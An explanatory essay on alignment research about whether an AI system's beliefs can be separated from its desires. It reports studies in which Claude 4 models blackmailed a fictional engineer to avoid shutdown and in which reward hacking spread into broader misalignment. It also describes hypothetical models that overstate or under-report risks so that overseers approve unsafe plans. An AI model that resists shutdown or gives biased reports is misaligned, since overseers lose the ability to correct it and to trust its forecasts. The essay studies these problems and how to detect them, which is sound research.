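In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They filtered out most of this text for one model. For two others, they kept it and added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the training text, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios, divided into two groups. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group but not the second.

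| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence is stronger for good examples than for bad ones. Extra stories of bad behaviour had a small effect on the scenarios they covered and none on the others. After the same post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. But the model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, which is the opposite of what a self-fulfilling prophecy would produce. Tice and colleagues used small models, mostly one training run per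 condition, and questions with only two possible answers.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model similar to its o4-mini. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and post-training. OpenAI then trained the models to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the good documents still helped and the bad ones did harm, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, models trained on either set usually did about equally well, and at least as well as a model that had read neither. In tests where the model acted with tools, the three versions scored about the same on average.

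### Belief, values or attention

These results may have explanations other than expectation. OpenAI suggests that documents about misbehaviour of either kind make the subject more salient, so the model detects when a situation requires care. This would explain why stories about bad AI sometimes helped, which would not happen if the model simply did what it expected.

Documents can also teach values. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had covered too few such situations, so the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports the idea that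 expectations affect behavior.

Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate runs, the benefits of the documents about principles lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. But the stories also described the characters' reasons, so the model may have learned what to value as well as what to expect. Reasons clearly mattered when Kutasov and colleagues trained on examples of good conduct. Examples alone reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent, and examples with better ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 per cent.

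*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows how such documents can guide later training. Two models were trained on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by affordability and the other by American culture. After identical fine-tuning on those preferences, the first model favoured affordable art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American political positions. In a test of harmful actions by AI agents, combining documents with fine-tuning reduced misbehaviour in one Qwen model from 68 to 5 per cent, a much larger reduction than either achieved alone.

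Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that this influence is easy to override. Their models assigned crews to trading ships, either following a charter of fair rules or seeking the lowest price. One model read 190 million tokens (word fragments) about dispatchers who follow the charter, then trained on 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice. When the aims later conflicted, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the lowest price cut this to 13 per cent.

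The model retained its knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before, but its choices reversed. Its stated beliefs therefore can't have controlled its choices by themselves. Reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task also removed most of the documents' effect in a model that answered without reasoning first. Google DeepMind likewise found that conversations demonstrating a trait effectively instilled it in Gemini 3 Flash after the model had been given documents about it.

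Changing what a model has read about a behaviour may not change how learning that behaviour affects the rest of what the model does. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. This was meant to work like inoculation prompting, but it didn't prevent the model from becoming more broadly misaligned when it learned to reward hack.

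A model may also learn how AI systems talk without applying this to itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) studied the stock phrase in which a chatbot says that, as an AI language model, it doesn't have feelings or similar states. After pretraining on four trillion tokens, which included such statements, an OLMo model could portray such a chatbot in a story but was very unlikely to complete the phrase this way. Supervised fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens then made the model speak as a chatbot itself, and the completion became about 200 times as likely.

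Even then, its expectations about itself may be mostly expectations about AI in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the models' own behaviour just as well (0.28). Fine-tuning a model on its own record taught it to make some narrow predictions about itself, but also changed the behaviour it was learning to predict.

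## Whether beliefs and desires can be separated again from the outside

Language models predict their own behaviour poorly, so anyone who wants to know what a system believes and wants needs other evidence. Its actual behaviour is ambiguous evidence, because the same behaviour usually fits many combinations of belief and desire.

### Moving a factor between the two parts

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty aims at the distribution

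π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp( r(x) / T ),

where π₀ is the starting model, r the reward and T the temperature. Take any positive function f(x), multiply the starting probabilities by it, and subtract T log f(x) from the reward. The two changes cancel, so the system behaves exactly as before.

With two options, the formula becomes a sum:

log odds of A = log starting odds of A + (reward of A − reward of B) / T.

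If a system chooses A 80 per cent of the time, an observer knows the total of the belief and desire terms but not the value of each. All four systems in the table are consistent with that 80 per cent.

| Starting probability of A | Reward of A minus reward of B | Chooses A at T = 1 | Chooses A at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 1.39 | 80% | 67% |
| 20% | 2.77 | 80% | 50% |
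| 95% | −1.56 | 80% | 90% |

The first system has no preference, while the third starts from a low probability of A but strongly favours A. Levine relies on this freedom to exchange probability for preference when he moves unequal starting probabilities into the reward. This is harmless when only the actions matter, but nobody can then recover the starting probabilities from the actions.

A designer who can change T can tell the four systems apart by their responses, shown in the last column, but only while the reward is still a separate term in the calculation. The temperature that users set on a finished language model rescales its final probabilities, so all four systems would respond to it identically.

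Developers who kept a copy of the starting model can better separate beliefs from desires. The logarithm of π(x)/π₀(x) equals r(x)/T plus a constant, which isolates what the reward added. It doesn't isolate all of the system's desires, because the starting model learned from text written by people with their own aims.

### Explaining behaviour by rewards and planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result about *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers someone's rewards from what they do. It describes a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Even an observer who can predict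 every action therefore can't recover the reward function.

For example, suppose a driver always turns left at a junction. Three explanations fit:

- The driver wants nothing and turns left whatever the rewards are.
- The driver wants to turn left and always takes the most rewarding action.
- The driver wants to avoid turning left and always takes the least rewarding action.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any correct explanation has to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three explanations above add only a few lines to that description, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so a person who sensibly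 pursues a goal is about as simple to describe as one who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

The explanation people would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include such details. This part of the case is argued informally rather than proved, and the formal results assume a programming language in which the basic operations are short.

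Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. Researchers make one when they run control as inference in reverse to infer desires from actions. They assume that people choose actions with probability proportional to their exponentiated value. But they then interpret a mistake that someone keeps repeating as something the person wants.

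### Preferences that fit two sets of beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann allow the planner to be irrational, but ambiguity remains even for a perfectly rational agent in the decision theory that Richard Jeffrey developed and Ethan Bolker put into axioms. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) sets out the mathematics. The agent ranks propositions such as "I leave the umbrella and it rains", and each proposition has a probability P and a utility U. If A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

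Let V(A) = P(A) × U(A). Bolker proved that another probability P' and another product V' represent the same preferences exactly when

V' = aV + bP and P' = cV + dP,

where ad − bc is positive, every possible proposition keeps a positive probability, and the probabilities still add up to one. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the new utility:

U' = (aU + b) / (cU + d).

If the average utility over everything is zero, a simple case is

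P'(A) = P(A) × (1 + cU(A)) and U'(A) = U(A) / (1 + cU(A)).

When c is positive, the agent's probability rises for whatever it likes and falls for whatever it dislikes, and the utilities shift to compensate.

In the example of the walker with the umbrella, the chance of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 5 for taking the umbrella, 10 for walking dry without it and 0 for getting wet. If the walker is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it, the average utility is 4.5. Subtracting this average from each utility and setting c = 0.1 gives a second description.

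| | Probability, first description | Utility, first description | Probability, second description | Utility, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves umbrella, dry | 0.20 | 5.5 | 0.31 | 3.5 |
| Leaves umbrella, rain | 0.30 | −4.5 | 0.165 | −8.2 |
| Takes umbrella, dry | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Takes umbrella, rain | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.48 |

Taking the umbrella is better in both descriptions, with values of 0.5 against −0.5 in the first and 0.48 against −0.53 in the second. But the second walker expects a 65 per cent chance of dry weather after leaving the umbrella and only 40 per cent after taking it. This is self-delusion, because the walker treats its own choice as evidence about the weather. Its stronger dislike of getting wet exactly hides the delusion from an observer.

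The descriptions even differ on whether rain is more likely than dry weather, since the first gives rain 60 per cent and the second 48. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, explain that such differences are unavoidable. In this theory, two probability functions that rank all propositions in the same order must be identical, so two different functions must rank at least one pair of propositions differently.

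Further evidence doesn't show which description is correct. If both walkers see dark clouds and update by Bayes' rule, their preferences still agree. An observer could compare the second walker's forecast with the weather and find that only 40 per cent of the days when the walker leaves the umbrella behind are dry. But choosing the first description for this reason assumes that the walker's beliefs are accurate, which is what the observer wanted to find out.

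Savage's theory avoids the problem by requiring more preferences. The agent must rank every way of attaching outcomes to states, including gambles that could never take place, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions that it considers possible. Broome notes that Jeffrey's theory still fixes the probabilities in one case, when utilities have no upper or lower limit, because the factor 1 + cU would then be negative somewhere unless c is zero.

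The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other ways to determine an agent's probabilities and utilities. James Joyce adds direct conditions on which events the agent considers more likely, and Richard Bradley adds preferences about "if" statements. Both require more than a ranking of ordinary propositions. The draft *realism and representations in decision theory* gives examples in which replacing the probability p with another number, such as 9p + 1, produces the same preferences when combined with utilities by a suitably different rule.

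### Are probability and utility two sides of one thing?

Some AI researchers conclude from Bolker's theorem that probability and utility have no meaning apart from each other. They picture each event as an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose height is its probability times its utility, so the arrow's slope is the event's utility. Combining two mutually exclusive events adds their arrows. Rotating all the arrows together, within limits, changes every probability and utility but keeps the slopes in the same order. On this view, a probability partly measures how much the agent cares about what happens in a possible world.

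In finance, for example, traders often price options with "risk-neutral" probabilities. These typically give bad outcomes more weight than their real frequency, because investors especially dislike losing money when times are bad. The numbers obey the rules of probability and lead to the right prices, but an insurer who used them to predict how often markets crash would usually overestimate.

Critics find the rotated beliefs hard to accept because they link an umbrella to the weather when nothing connects the two. Defenders agree that the link is strange but point out that the axioms permit it. A stronger objection is that this freedom exists only when preferences are our only evidence. We have more evidence if we know how an agent forms its estimates, or can ask it for forecasts and check them. The theorem is therefore a reason to be careful when inferring beliefs from choices, but it doesn't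 prove that the agent has no separate beliefs. The same limitation makes it hard to tell from behaviour whether brains store desires as predictions.

### Estimating first and acting second

Control theory gives a reason to look for separate beliefs inside a system. According to its *separation principle*, an agent that can't see everything can, under broad conditions, achieve the best possible behaviour with two parts. One part estimates the state of the world from past observations and actions, and the other chooses an action from that estimate. The problem is defined using only observations, actions and rewards, so the beliefs come from the solution.

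The simplest case has linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a cost that grows with the square of the error. The best action is

action = −K × estimated state,

where K is a fixed matrix. K depends on the dynamics and the costs, and it is the same matrix the controller would use if it could see the state directly. The estimate comes from the *Kalman filter*, which weighs predictions against noisy measurements and ignores the costs.

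Suppose a heating system predicts a room temperature of 18 degrees with a variance of 1, while its thermometer reads 20 degrees with a variance of 3. The filter gives the reading a weight of 1/(1 + 3) and estimates 18.5 degrees. If the target is 21 degrees and the controller closes half the gap, it heats the room by 1.25 degrees. Raising the target to 23 degrees increases the heating to 2.25 degrees but leaves the estimate at 18.5. A better thermometer, with a variance of 1, raises the estimate to 19 degrees, but the controller still closes half the gap.

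In general, a single best estimate isn't enough, and the agent has to keep a probability for every possible state. After action a and observation o, it updates its belief b by

new b(s') ∝ p(o | s') × Σ p(s' | s, a) b(s).

This formula doesn't include the reward. The controller then plans with the belief as its current state, and the plan can include actions that improve the belief. For example, a robot with a poor distance sensor may take a detour past a landmark to find out where it is. In the linear case, a detour has no such benefit because the agent's future uncertainty doesn't depend on what it does.

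*Belief-State Engine* (2026) turns the principle into design rules for agents built on language models. The agent must update its belief from the previous belief and the latest action and observation, without rereading the raw history. The belief must contain everything needed to predict the state and the next observation, and the policy may depend on the history only through the belief.

But the separation principle describes what a designer can build, and training may produce something else. A network that learns only from rewards can map histories directly to actions without a separate estimate of the state. According to *orthogonality is expensive*, developers often favour such systems because they cost less to run, although a policy learned for one reward may do badly under another.

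Limited computation also weakens the separation. Estimating everything about the world is wasteful when only some of it affects the reward, so an efficient agent tracks what matters to its goals. This is fairly harmless if the agent's desires affect only which questions it considers, but much less so if they also affect its answers. The separation can also fail when the agent has a wrong model of the world or interacts with other agents.

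### Changing the reward or the world

The separation principle suggests a test that requires more than observing behaviour. An experimenter can change the reward while keeping the world the same, then change the world while keeping the reward the same. If beliefs and desires are separate, the first change should affect only the desires and the second only the beliefs.

In the two-action example, action 1 gives +10 or −10 on the toss of a fair coin, and action 2 gives +6 or +4. If the experimenter raises the +10 prize to +1,000, the system's forecast for the coin should stay at 50 per cent. If the coin instead starts to land well only a quarter of the time, the forecast should fall to 25 per cent, but the system should still prefer +10 to +6. A planner that conditions on success would fail the first test, because a larger prize makes it even more certain that the coin will land well.

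The experimenter has to measure the forecast as well as the action, because with a prize of 1,000, action 1 is the better choice on average and an agent with accurate beliefs would switch to it too. This isn't possible for some systems, such as the standard Decision Transformer, which predict only actions. Retraining a network on a new reward can also change its forecasts by accident, so the experiment needs a comparison in which the reward changes for something unrelated to the coin.

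An earlier experiment came close to this test. GPT-4's estimate of the average hours people spent on an invented hobby barely changed when the prompt praised or criticised the hobby, but its answer changed when it was asked for the number that "came to mind". This suggests that the model contained a separate estimate of the average, and researchers have begun to look for such estimates directly.

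### Belief states inside networks

A *hidden Markov model* is a machine that moves between hidden states and emits a letter at each step. Someone who sees only the letters can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden state. With three states, these probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle, and the points for different letter sequences often form an intricate pattern. In 2024, Shai and colleagues found this pattern inside small transformers trained on such sequences.

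Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for it in six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Without training the language models further, they gave them sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. They then fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, to recover the correct belief at each step. R², which measures the fit, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average. The best probes reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 across models and sequences, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs did very poorly.

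A model could predict the next letter well without tracking hidden states, because two hidden states may make the same next letter likely but lead to different letters later. Balcells and colleagues therefore tested whether their probes recovered more about the hidden states than could be calculated linearly from the correct next-letter probabilities. The probes did so for two of the four families of hidden Markov models. The results for a third family were mixed, and in the fourth the two quantities carry the same information, so no linear probe could distinguish them.

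The researchers also replaced the model's internal belief with one from a different sequence. The model then predicted the letters that the new belief implied, whereas inserting a random belief did not move the predictions towards those letters. This is better evidence than the probes alone, because it shows that the model uses this part of its activity. But next-letter probabilities are part of the belief, and they could account for much of the effect. It is still unresolved whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

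For most combinations of model and sequence, the model's internal activity also contained better predictions than its final output. So a model's answer can be less accurate than the information it already holds, even when nobody has rewarded it for a particular answer.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied a small transformer trained on the record of two systems that respond to each other. The transformer represented its beliefs about the two systems separately, with an R² of at least 0.992 for each after 50,000 training steps. This is encouraging for reading beliefs about an agent separately from beliefs about its surroundings, though both systems followed simple artificial rules.

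Results are weaker for natural-looking text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on documents steered by a hidden variable with eight possible values. The best layer gave an R² of 0.49, and the value it ranked most likely was correct 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a group of features that are active together can look like a belief without representing one, because each feature may cover a different range of the same contextual variable. In its search of a language model's features, only one cluster passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

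These experiments show that networks trained to predict can represent beliefs, but none of them gave the model a preference among outcomes, so they don't show whether those beliefs stay accurate when the model prefers one. A direct test would attach a reward to one of the hidden states, keep that state's frequency the same, and measure whether its decoded probability rises.

Agents trained on rewards are closer to the case that matters. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compares agents trained only on reward with agents that also learn to predict what they will observe. The tasks are simple ones, such as two-armed slot machines, for which researchers can calculate the ideal beliefs. Predictive training brought the agents' internal states closer to those beliefs. Because a successful probe shows only a correlation, the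 paper adds a stricter test of whether the agents' internal states work like the ideal ones.

### Writing beliefs down

Designers can try to make probes unnecessary by requiring an agent to state its beliefs. In *Agent-BRACE* (2026), one model lists claims about the situation and rates how likely each is, and another chooses the action. Earlier agents often kept only their best guess, which discards the uncertainty a good controller needs.

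But putting beliefs in separate text doesn't guarantee that they are separate from desires. *Agent-BRACE* trains the belief model and the acting model together with reinforcement learning. If the belief model's reward depends on whether the agent succeeds, it may learn to write whatever makes the acting model perform well. Suppose the acting model is too cautious and tries a door only when the belief model describes it as "almost certainly" unlocked. The belief model can then get more reward by overstating the odds. A designer could prevent this by training the belief model only on the accuracy of its claims, as long as the claims don't themselves change the outcome.

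### What an overseer can do with a forecast

An overseer who approves an AI system's plans needs to know what would happen if they were carried out. Suppose a software update has a 20 per cent chance of deleting customer data, and the overseer approves only updates with a risk below 5 per cent. If training has favoured reassuring answers by two points of reward at temperature 1, the reported odds of data loss fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × exp(−2), or about 0.034. The reported risk is then about 3 per cent, so the overseer approves the update.

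A single report can't reveal the error, because an update that really had a 3 per cent risk could produce the same report. An overseer who knew the exact size of the bias could correct for it, but developers rarely know this for a trained model. With a long record of similar updates, the overseer would notice that far more than 3 per cent of them had failed. That check works for frequent, minor failures but is far less useful for rare disasters, because the overseer needs an accurate forecast before the first one occurs.

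Internal evidence is most valuable in those cases. If a probe has tracked true frequencies on ordinary updates and gives 20 per cent when the system reports 3 per cent, the overseer has grounds to reject the plan. But if training has shifted the internal estimate as well, the probe and the report will give the same wrong number. Developers would therefore need to test the probe on events with known frequencies while varying how much the system gains from each outcome.
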